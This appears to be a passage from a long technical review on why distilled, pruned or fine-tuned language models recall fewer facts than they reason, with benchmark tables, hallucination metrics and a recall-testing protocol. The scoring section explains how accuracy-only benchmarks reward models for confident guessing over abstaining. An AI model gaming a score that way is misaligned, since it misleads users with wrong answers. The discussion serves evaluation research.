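| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (671 billion) | 73.3 | 17.0 | 28.5 | 79.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 65.6 | 13.3 | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.4 | 2.7 | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | not tested | not tested | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.2 | 0.0 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

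The 32-billion-parameter student kept 88 per cent of R1's AIME score but only 16 per cent of its MuSiQue score. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between R1's 73.3 per cent and the student's 64.4 is fewer than three problems. MuSiQue exaggerates differences in recall. If a question needs two unrelated facts, a model that recalls 80 per cent of such facts can answer about 64 per cent of the questions, while one that recalls 40 per cent can answer only 16 per cent.

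The 70-billion-parameter Llama student and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student had the same teacher and reason about equally well, but the Llama student scored five times as high on MuSiQue. Before distillation, the Llama model had already scored more than twice as high as the Qwen model on SimpleQA, so the students' facts seem to come mostly from their own pretraining.

Three of the four models fell further behind R1 on SimpleQA, and the fourth gained no more than a tenth of a point on it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 16 points on TriviaQA, a drop too large to dismiss as noise. Some of this may be a failure to recall facts that the model still holds. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* describes distilled models that repeat versions of the same mistaken idea, or reach one answer in their reasoning and then give another.

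Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model whose reasoning was distilled from larger Qwen models, shows a milder version of the pattern. It scored 5.2 per cent on SimpleQA, down from its base model's 7.8, and 62.3 per cent on TriviaQA, up from 60.6.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus has 14 billion parameters and was trained partly on a larger model's reasoning. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested it on more than a hundred short factual questions that team members wrote about their own specialist subjects. The Phi model answered 27.6 per cent correctly and 69.9 per cent wrongly, while a later version of R1 answered 73.7 per cent correctly and 25.0 per cent wrongly. The result shows how few of these facts a small model that reasons well can recall, but not whether distillation is the reason, because R1 was not the Phi model's teacher and the test did not include the same Phi model before its reasoning training.

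### Removing parameters from a finished model

Pruning starts from a model that has already learned its facts. A pruning program estimates which parameters matter least, sets them to zero and may adjust the rest to compensate. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters and compared the effects on fact recall and on in-context learning, the ability to use information supplied in the prompt.

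Pruning could remove 30 per cent of the parameters before accuracy on closed-book questions from TriviaQA fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value. For closed-book questions from WebQuestions, the limit was 40 per cent. When the prompt included a text with the answer, the limit rose to between 50 and 60 per cent.

A model might ignore such a text and recall the answer, so Jin and colleagues also supplied texts that contradicted the facts and asked for the answer in the text. Models could still do this with 70 per cent of their parameters removed. In another task, which required no world knowledge, the models had to work out from a few examples how to sort numbers into two groups, and they could still do so with 60 per cent removed.

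Models trained at a smaller size from the start differed from larger ones in the same way, so the result isn't just a side effect of the pruning method. The smaller Llama model was also trained on less text than the larger one, but the two OPT models were trained on the same amount.

Some later results support this. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), question answering scores collapsed abruptly as pruning increased, while the larger models' reasoning scores stayed nearly flat until 50 to 60 per cent of the parameters had been removed.

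Pruning does not always spare reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues removed half the parameters of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, its AIME score fell by almost two-thirds, from 65.6 to 23.3, and its MuSiQue score fell by half, from 13.3 to 6.7. They conclude that the number of parameters matters more for knowledge than for reasoning, but here the score on AIME, a reasoning test, fell by a larger share than the score on MuSiQue, which also requires knowledge. Their conclusion fits the easier reasoning tests better. On FOLIO, which asks whether a conclusion follows from given statements, the same model's score fell only from 79.8 to 71.6.

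Answer length probably explains part of this. Solving a competition problem can take thousands of tokens, and one mistake can spoil the whole solution, whereas sorting an example into one of two groups can take a single token. Jin and colleagues' tasks all had short answers.

Removing whole layers seems to do a different kind of damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with layers removed could regain up to 90 per cent of their original performance on classification tasks, but much less on mathematics and programming. One such model still had trouble with simple arithmetic after nearly 100 billion more tokens of training. Each layer is a step in computing the next token, so a model with fewer layers has fewer steps to work something out. Extra passes through the same layers had the opposite effect on the looped models in the training experiments.

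A pruned model that fails a closed-book question may not have lost the fact for good. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) argues from its experiments that compression mostly displaces knowledge and makes it harder to reach. If so, closed-book tests overstate how much knowledge pruning destroys, just as they understate how much an intact model has encoded. Quantization harmed R1 much less. The model still scored 17.0 on MuSiQue with its parameters rounded to an average of about 2.5 bits each.

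### Training on facts the student lacks

Training on answers from a teacher that knows more may teach a student model to make up facts. Suppose the training set includes a question about where the 1988 Breeders' Cup horse races were held, with the teacher's answer, Churchill Downs. If the student already stores this fact, training makes it easier to recall. If it doesn't, the student can only learn to name a racecourse without any stored reason for choosing that one. After many such examples, it may give plausible racecourses, dates and people whenever a question calls for them, even when it doesn't know the answer. For this reason, Gudibande and colleagues suggested that developers might do better not to imitate a stronger model's facts.

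Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a related idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the model each question many times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell:

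accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. A model that has learned everything in a set split evenly between known and unknown examples should therefore score about 36.4 per cent. If training stops when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, it should score about 40.6 per cent.

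Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 per cent at its best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and 25.8 per cent after 50. Between those two points, its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. A student that sees each of its teacher's answers only a few times may avoid much of this loss.

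The hallucination that Gekhman and colleagues report is mostly the loss of facts that the model could recall before. Their experiment does not measure whether the model became more willing to guess about things it had never known. The difference matters for distillation because guessing would call for more examples of abstention, while forgetting would call for a way of adding facts that disrupts existing knowledge less.

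Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause of the forgetting. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with codes.

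They attribute this to interference. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so an adjustment that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to their overlap. With 10,000 new places, forgetting rose steadily with this overlap. It was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for mixtures of names and codes, and 10.3 for realistic names.

Kaplan and colleagues regard this as evidence against two other explanations, a shortage of capacity and a learned habit of answering, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Choosing among about 200 countries takes at most 7.6 bits, so a million places need at most about 7.6 million bits. A model of this size could store some 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, so the new facts would have used too little of its capacity to test the first explanation well. The researchers also tracked only facts that the model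 already knew, so they could not see whether it began to guess more about facts it didn't know.

Their remedy was a kind of distillation. They saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, used it as the teacher, and penalised the student for drifting from the copy's probabilities. On real questions, this cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Matching a teacher's probabilities can evidently protect facts if the teacher is an earlier copy of the same model.

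### A direct test with a larger teacher

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the guessing claim on a student and a larger model. They built a training set from Llama 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, keeping the right answers and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They built a second set in the same way from Llama 13B's answers, then trained Llama 7B on each set separately. The table gives its percentage results on 17,524 new questions, averaged over five lengths of training.

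| Source of the training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B itself | 40.2 | 4.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 13B | 44.7 | 8.5 | 46.8 |

The student gave roughly twice as many wrong answers when trained on the larger model's answers instead of its own, and Wee and Baghdadi conclude that a mismatch between the student's knowledge and the training answers contributes to hallucination. But the student also attempted about 1,570 more questions on average, and the additional answers were split almost exactly evenly between right and wrong. Training on its own answers had made it very cautious, and training on the larger model's answers made it less so.

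The larger model knew more, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know". That alone could have made the student more willing to answer, even without a mismatch. To test this, researchers could delete "I don't know" examples from Llama 7B's own set until both sets had the same share of them. If the wrong answers still doubled only with the larger model's set, the mismatch would be the likely cause.

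Written reasoning may add another problem. Developers often keep or reward reasoning if its final answer is right, even if earlier steps are false. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back and then answers correctly, training reinforces the false sentence along with the rest. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines this effect in six open models trained by reinforcement learning on factual questions.

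They turned such false statements into multiple-choice questions and tested the models before and after training. The models chose the false statement 4.8 points more often after training had reinforced it, compared with 0.2 points for false statements that had played no part in training. Whether the model had taken the statement back made almost no difference. The effect is small, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether the models would volunteer the false statements.

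However, on TriviaQA, 42 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reasoning sentences contained false statements, as did 27 per cent of the 14-billion model's. Atmakuru and Goyal trained each model on its own reasoning, but a student trained to reproduce a teacher's reasoning word for word would probably learn its false statements too. Keeping only examples with correct final answers would not remove those statements.

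### Whether distillation causes the loss

The opposing view is that a distilled model recalls few facts because it is small, and that distillation only helps it use the knowledge it has more effectively. Much of the R1 comparison supports this. R1-Distill-Llama-8B trails R1 by 24.6 points on SimpleQA, but the Llama model it was distilled from already trailed R1 by 21.3 points. On TriviaQA, however, half of the distilled model's 31.8-point gap with R1 appeared only after distillation.

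Models trained without a teacher also invent facts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained from scratch on fictional biographies gave false details about people they had never encountered, though they were less confident in these than in the true details they gave about people they had encountered. A large student can still recall facts well after distillation. DeepSeek transferred R1-style reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, which is as large as R1, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) places it ahead of other open models on SimpleQA.

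The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who compared students of the same size trained on the same text with and without a teacher. The students had 1 billion parameters, and the teachers came from the same OLMo-2 family. When the students started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. The result changed in mid-training, a later stage in which developers continue pretraining on a smaller, better-chosen collection of text. Here the students had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before training on another 60 billion. The table gives average scores with a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

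| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Recall | Reasoning after post-training | Recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Text and teacher, α = 0.5 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Teacher only where it is confident | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Distillation improved reasoning by 10 points and reduced recall by 1.3 points. After all the models went through the same post-training, the gap in recall nearly disappeared.

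The explanation lies in the teacher's confidence. In the simplest version of the loss, distillation replaces the target of 100 per cent for the correct next token with

target = 1 − α + αq

where q is the probability that the teacher gives this token. With α = 0.5, the target is 95 per cent if the teacher is 90 per cent sure, and only 55 per cent if it is 10 per cent sure. Teachers were much surer of the next token in mathematics than in ordinary web text, so distillation weakened the lessons in mathematics much less.

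The same rule explains why the training stage matters. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67 per cent of the facts on which the teacher was most certain and 5 per cent of those on which it was least certain. The facts left for mid-training were mainly ones the teacher could not help with, and for the hardest of these, distillation roughly halved how strongly training pushed the student towards the right answer. When He and colleagues used the teacher only on the 20 per cent of tokens where it was most confident, reasoning improved further and recall fell by one point. This model also had the best recall of the three after post-training.

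The opposing view is largely right about distillation on probabilities. Training on the teacher's probabilities slightly slowed the learning of rare facts in one stage, and a better choice of tokens made up for most of the slowdown. The student's size mattered far more than this slowdown in the comparisons of released models.

The R1-Distill models are a harder case because they trained on text their teacher wrote instead of on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary text. This changed the text, the style of answering and the facts all at once. To separate these effects, researchers could train three copies of one pretrained model on the same number of tokens. The first would learn from R1's reasoning, the second from correct solutions to the same problems that the pretrained model had generated itself, and the third from R1's reasoning with the facts the pretrained model lacked removed.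 Before and after training, the researchers would test which facts each copy had encoded, which it could recall and how often it abstained.

If the copy trained on its own solutions lost as many facts as the others, the cause would be further training on mathematics, not the teacher. If only the copy trained on unfamiliar facts began to guess more, the claim that distillation teaches a student to make up facts would have the good evidence it now lacks.

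## Measuring recall separately from reasoning

A developer who tests a distilled model only on mathematics and programming may never notice the facts it lacks. Other general tests also miss such gaps, to varying degrees. Li measured this weakness by checking how closely open models' scores on four well-known benchmarks, taken from the developers' announcements, follow model size. For each benchmark, Li then repeated the calculation using the same models' scores on the Incompressible Knowledge Probes.

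| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Same models, Li's probes | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 89% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 69% | 90% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 90% | 1.99 points |

At these rates, a new model with 33 billion parameters should beat a year-old model of the same size by about 24 points on GPQA Diamond, but by less than half a point on SimpleQA. A small new model can therefore match a much larger old one on science questions and still recall far fewer facts. The GPQA paper describes its questions as "Google-proof", meaning that a search engine is of little help, so it makes sense that stored facts matter less on them.

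The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models. By a standard approximation, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 64 to 98 per cent, and the interval for GPQA Diamond runs from about 24 to 74. The comparison within one set of models is stronger evidence. In that set, size explains 52 per cent of the variation in GPQA scores and 90 per cent in Li's probes. Developers seldom publish these scores for their smallest models, which would do little better than chance.

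Results for OpenAI's "Pro" models, which reason for longer, support the same conclusion. GPT-5 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5 on Li's probes, and GPT-5.5 Pro only 0.9 points higher than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 Pro is an exception, with a gain of 5.5 points.

Averaging many tests into one score hides missing facts even more. In the Intelligence Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, accuracy on closed-book factual questions has a weight of 10 per cent and coding has a weight of 25 per cent. If a model's accuracy on the factual questions is 30 percentage points lower, its index score falls by 3 points, and a coding score 12 points higher makes up the loss.

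### How AA-Omniscience works

The factual part of that index is a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Examples include the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8), and who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy (Carl Ginet).

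GPT-5 generated the questions from official documentation and other established sources, then revised or discarded the vague ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough. As with SimpleQA, a score therefore doesn't show how a model would do on ordinary questions.

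Models answer without tools or documents. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses with these four grades, in that order, the three main measures are

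accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones. Combining the formulas gives

index = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

Suppose two invented models each take a test of 1,000 questions and give no partially correct answers.

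| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong | 600 | 200 |
| Abstained | 100 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 29% |
| Omniscience Index | −30 | 10 |

Model A is right on only a third of the questions it answers, compared with 60 per cent for model B, yet the two would tie in a ranking by accuracy across all questions.

Among the open models that Jackson and colleagues tested, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not reliably fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model, scored higher on the index than some models of similar or larger size. The index also ranked models quite differently from the firm's general score. GPT-OSS-120B did well on the general score but poorly on the index, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older and very large model, had a better index score than several newer models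 with higher general scores.

### Haiku and GPT-5 in 2025

In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. By the formula above, Haiku's index was about −6 and GPT-5's about −10, so Haiku scored higher despite answering fewer than half as many questions correctly.

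Jackson and colleagues count Haiku among the more reliable models. It answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5, because it gave definite answers less often. When it did give one, it was right only about 42 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5, at 44 per cent.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. It also led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, so even an overall score for recall does not show differences between subjects.

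### Scores in late 2026

Recall in the leading models has improved greatly since then. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, the highest up to that point.

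The following month the firm replaced the test with a version of 3,000 questions. It dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and an index, now called the Net Score, of 67. Judging by the difference between the two, it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly.

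| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | original | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | original | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The last column and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly.

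More guessing can also offset a gain in knowledge, leaving the index unchanged. Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 (65.4 per cent), but its hallucination rate was 9 points higher, and both models scored about 43 on the index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points on its predecessor even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent. In a September comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

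A small part of the Fable models' scores may come from a different model, because Anthropic can reroute messages that its safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8 per cent of tasks across its Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions.

Very small models have scored at the opposite extreme. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports an index of −83 on the original test for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. A version without reasoning training scored −75, and Qwen3-8B scored −66. Correct and wrong answers together cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a model with an index of −83 answered at most 8.5 per cent of the questions correctly and at least 83 per cent wrongly. Qwen3-8B answered at most 17 per cent correctly.

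Some newer small models abstain far more. LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8 per cent on the new version, one of the three lowest results, so its Net Score cannot be below −8 even if it knows none of the answers. On the original test, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1 per cent for MiniCPM5-1B.

The lower hallucination rate helps anyone who might otherwise have believed the wrong answers, but it isn't evidence that these models store more facts. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero. By this rate alone, LFM3-1.7B looks much better than Fable 5.2, even though Fable 5.2 answers nearly four in five questions correctly.

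### Penalties for wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who want to lead accuracy rankings therefore have a reason to train their models to answer everything. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument when it launched AA-Omniscience.

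Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that has a probability *q* of being right gains on average from answering only if

q − k(1 − q) > 0, or q > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the model is more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure |
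| 0.5 | 33% sure |
| 1 | 50% sure |
| 3 | 75% sure |
| 9 | 90% sure |

They want the instructions to state this threshold, so that a model can use it to decide whether to answer. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if every other test still rewards guessing. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50 per cent, but the threshold isn't stated in its prompt. A model that interprets the prompt as requiring near-certainty will abstain when it is 60 per cent sure, and will score lower on average than if it had answered.

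The F-score, which Wei and colleagues proposed for SimpleQA, penalises guessing less than one might expect. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. Without partial answers, this works out as

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

Attempting one more question raises a model's expected F-score if the answer's chance of being right is above half the current score. At an F-score of 40 per cent, any guess that is more than 20 per cent likely to be right therefore helps. The threshold is never above 50 per cent, because the F-score cannot exceed 100 per cent.

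One objection to penalties is that their size is arbitrary and can change which model ranks higher. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Claude 4.5 Haiku finishes ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 has 23 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 28 more wrong ones, so it leads at any penalty below 23/28, or about 0.8. At half a point, GPT-5 scores about 14 and Haiku about 5. No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong quiz answer.

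Another objection is that a model that always abstains would have scored 0 in 2025, placing it fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that even the model that abstained most attempted 42 per cent of the questions. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always abstains would still score 0.

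A score of zero for a model that never answers is defensible as a measure of whether asking it does more good than harm, and is misleading only as a ranking of knowledge. The firm's Intelligence Index now counts accuracy and hallucination separately, with a weight of 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for one minus the hallucination rate. The problem remains, because a model that never answers is never wrong and so gets the full 5 points. Fable 5.2 gets about 10 points for both parts together.

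Accuracy-only scoring can also be useful when the aim is to find out what a model has stored, since abstentions hide knowledge. On Li's probes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent and the later Sonnet 4 only 51.1. On tier 5, Sonnet 4 abstained on 85 per cent of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 15 per cent. Sonnet 4 may well have stored as much, but its score can't show this. A prompt that encourages an answer is better for measuring knowledge, while one that states a penalty for wrong answers is better for measuring how safely a model uses that knowledge.

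### FACTS Parametric

*The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect what people want to know and whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. AA-Omniscience draws on specialised documentation and favours recent sources, so it is harder to rule out that a fact was missing from the training text. The dates of the facts are unlikely to matter much, though, because fewer than 2 per cent of the original AA-Omniscience questions concerned information first published in 2025.

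In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning had much the same effects on FACTS Parametric as on SimpleQA. It seldom improved accuracy. The share of wrong answers fell by about 8 points for both Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but rose by more than 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. SimpleQA's obscure subjects therefore do not fully explain the weak effect on accuracy.

### Leaked questions, faulty questions and grading errors

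If a test's questions and answers enter the training text, a model may learn those facts, and its score becomes a poor measure of how well it knows the thousands of similar facts the test was meant to represent. Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of its questions for this reason. When version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. Because the public sample was new, this mainly shows that it is representative. If a gap opened later, it would suggest that developers had trained on the public questions.

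Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so keeping them private doesn't fully protect them. Writing new questions is safer, and Li estimates that a fresh set of probes about different subjects would take a few hours of computing.

New questions introduce new errors into the answer key, especially when they cover obscure subjects. When Li checked rare facts from Wikidata against the web, about 95 per cent of founding years were right, but only 75 per cent of founders and 25 per cent of company headquarters. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, which it had left for San Jose in 2019, so a test based on Wikidata would mark the correct answer wrong.

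Such faults matter more as models improve. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent of SimpleQA was faulty. If the same were true of AA-Omniscience and every faulty question produced an apparent error, these questions would account for a quarter of Fable 5.2's wrong answers. As Jackson and colleagues mention, the benchmark may also be somewhat biased in favour of OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 wrote and revised the original questions.

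Automatic graders now make few mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that theirs differed from human judgments on two of 300 responses, and Li puts the error rate at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. These graders are much more accurate than the simple text matching that Roberts and colleagues used in 2020.

Grading instructions can still be inconsistent. The 2025 grading prompt for AA-Omniscience counts "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is "28". This probably changes rankings little, since the same grader scores every model, but a model that often adds decimals could have a few correct answers marked as only partially correct.

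### A protocol for testing recall

Someone comparing two models, or two settings of one model, can combine the best features of these tests:

1. Write short questions with one stable answer and group them by rarity, using page views or document counts where possible. Grouping them by which models fail would favour or penalise those same models. With 200 questions per group, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

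2. Concentrate on groups in which the models get some questions right and some wrong. For open models of very different sizes, Li found that the third of the seven tiers was the most informative. Its scores ranged from nearly zero to 97 per cent. The strongest models need rarer facts.

3. Check every answer against a source, and have a second person answer a sample of the questions. Keep most of the set private and replace it from time to time.

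4. Turn off search and all other tools, and record any switch to a fallback model. An assistant that quietly searches the web will seem to know nearly everything.

5. Run each model with reasoning off and on, using the same questions and the same instruction about abstaining. Allow enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and check that the model does not simply reason in its answer when reasoning is off.

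6. State the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. Then repeat the test with a prompt that asks for a best guess, to see how much knowledge the abstentions were hiding.

7. Draw several responses to each question, perhaps eight. Report the average, and also how many questions the model gets right at least once and how many it gets right nearly every time.

8. Have a person check a sample of the grades, including some abstentions and partial answers.

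Repeated sampling is more informative about individual questions than about the total score. Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on several models, and the index hardly changed. But a model that names the right year in all of eight attempts has almost certainly stored it, whereas a model that names it only once may be guessing. If a model never gives the right answer, a separate test of encoding, such as WikiProfile, is needed to determine whether it stored the fact.

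The results belong side by side, with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions each given as a share of all questions. The figures here are for an invented model.

| Questions | Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | off | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Common facts | on | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Rare facts | off | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| Rare facts | on | 14% | 66% | 20% |

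If the two groups are the same size, reasoning raises average accuracy from 45 to 48 per cent, but on rare facts it adds 2 correct answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 questions. A user of this model would do better to switch reasoning off for such questions, or to let the model look up the answers.

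## Choosing a model and supplying missing facts

A model can answer correctly without having stored a fact if the fact is in its context. The choice of model therefore depends on where the facts for a task come from and how much harm a wrong answer would do. In the table, "small" means fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

| What the task needs | Small model | Small model with reasoning | Small model with search | Large model without search |
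|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | Often good enough | Better if facts need combining | Little to gain | Safer for difficult documents |
| Common facts | Fair | Noticeably better | May help or harm | Best |
| Rare facts | Mostly fails | Little better, sometimes worse | Usually the best value | Much better, with gaps |
| Rare facts, costly errors | Only if it abstains reliably | The same | Good if someone can check the source | Only if it abstains reliably |

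Models of the same size differ a lot, so these are only starting points. A large model with search is usually the strongest option when cost and speed don't matter.

### Facts in the prompt

Some small models do well when the prompt supplies the facts. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) gave fine-tuned models a summary of the conversation so far and compared their answers with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.2 3B won 49.7 per cent of these comparisons. SmolLM3 3B and Gemma 3 4B are about the same size but did far worse.

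*LMMR* (2026) found a similar spread among eight models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, which answered HotpotQA questions using passages from the same retrieval system. Qwen3.5 4B matched the reference answer exactly 57 per cent of the time, Granite 4.0 Micro 3B 54 per cent and SmolLM3 3B 21 per cent. The paper's new retrieval method added less than 3 points for any model, so the choice of model mattered far more.

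*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports much worse results. Models with up to 7 billion parameters received a passage that contained the answer but failed to extract it 85 to 100 per cent of the time. Most often they ignored the passage altogether.

At least some small models can use the passages they are given. GPT-OSS-20B answered only about a quarter of HotpotQA questions from memory, so a model with 4 billion parameters that gets 57 per cent right is almost certainly using the passages. The more pessimistic result applies to standard prompts, and its authors suggest that fine-tuning for retrieval could help. Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. Anyone planning to use a small model with retrieved passages should test it on their own documents first.

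### Common facts

Reasoning is often a cheap way to improve recall of common facts. For example, it raised Olmo-3-7B-Think's TriviaQA score from 41 to 55 per cent. A large model will usually recall more, but it may not be worth its price if occasional mistakes do little harm.

Search can make a model's answers worse. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* found that adding retrieved text led models to get wrong 42 to 64 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The presence of extra text mattered more than its quality. One remedy is to search only when the model is unsure of its answer, but this works only if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

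### Rare facts

Longer reasoning is more useful for rare facts when the model can search. In Zhao and colleagues' test of GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, it raised the share of attempted questions answered correctly from about 71 to 87 per cent when the model had a search tool. Without one, the extra tokens only added wrong answers.

A very small model can do well with search if the answer is easy to find online. *Lucy* (2025) reports that Jan-nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 80.7 per cent on SimpleQA with web search, and that a later version scored 83.2 per cent. The paper lists 42.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1, apparently without search. SimpleQA suits search unusually well because a web page supports every answer.

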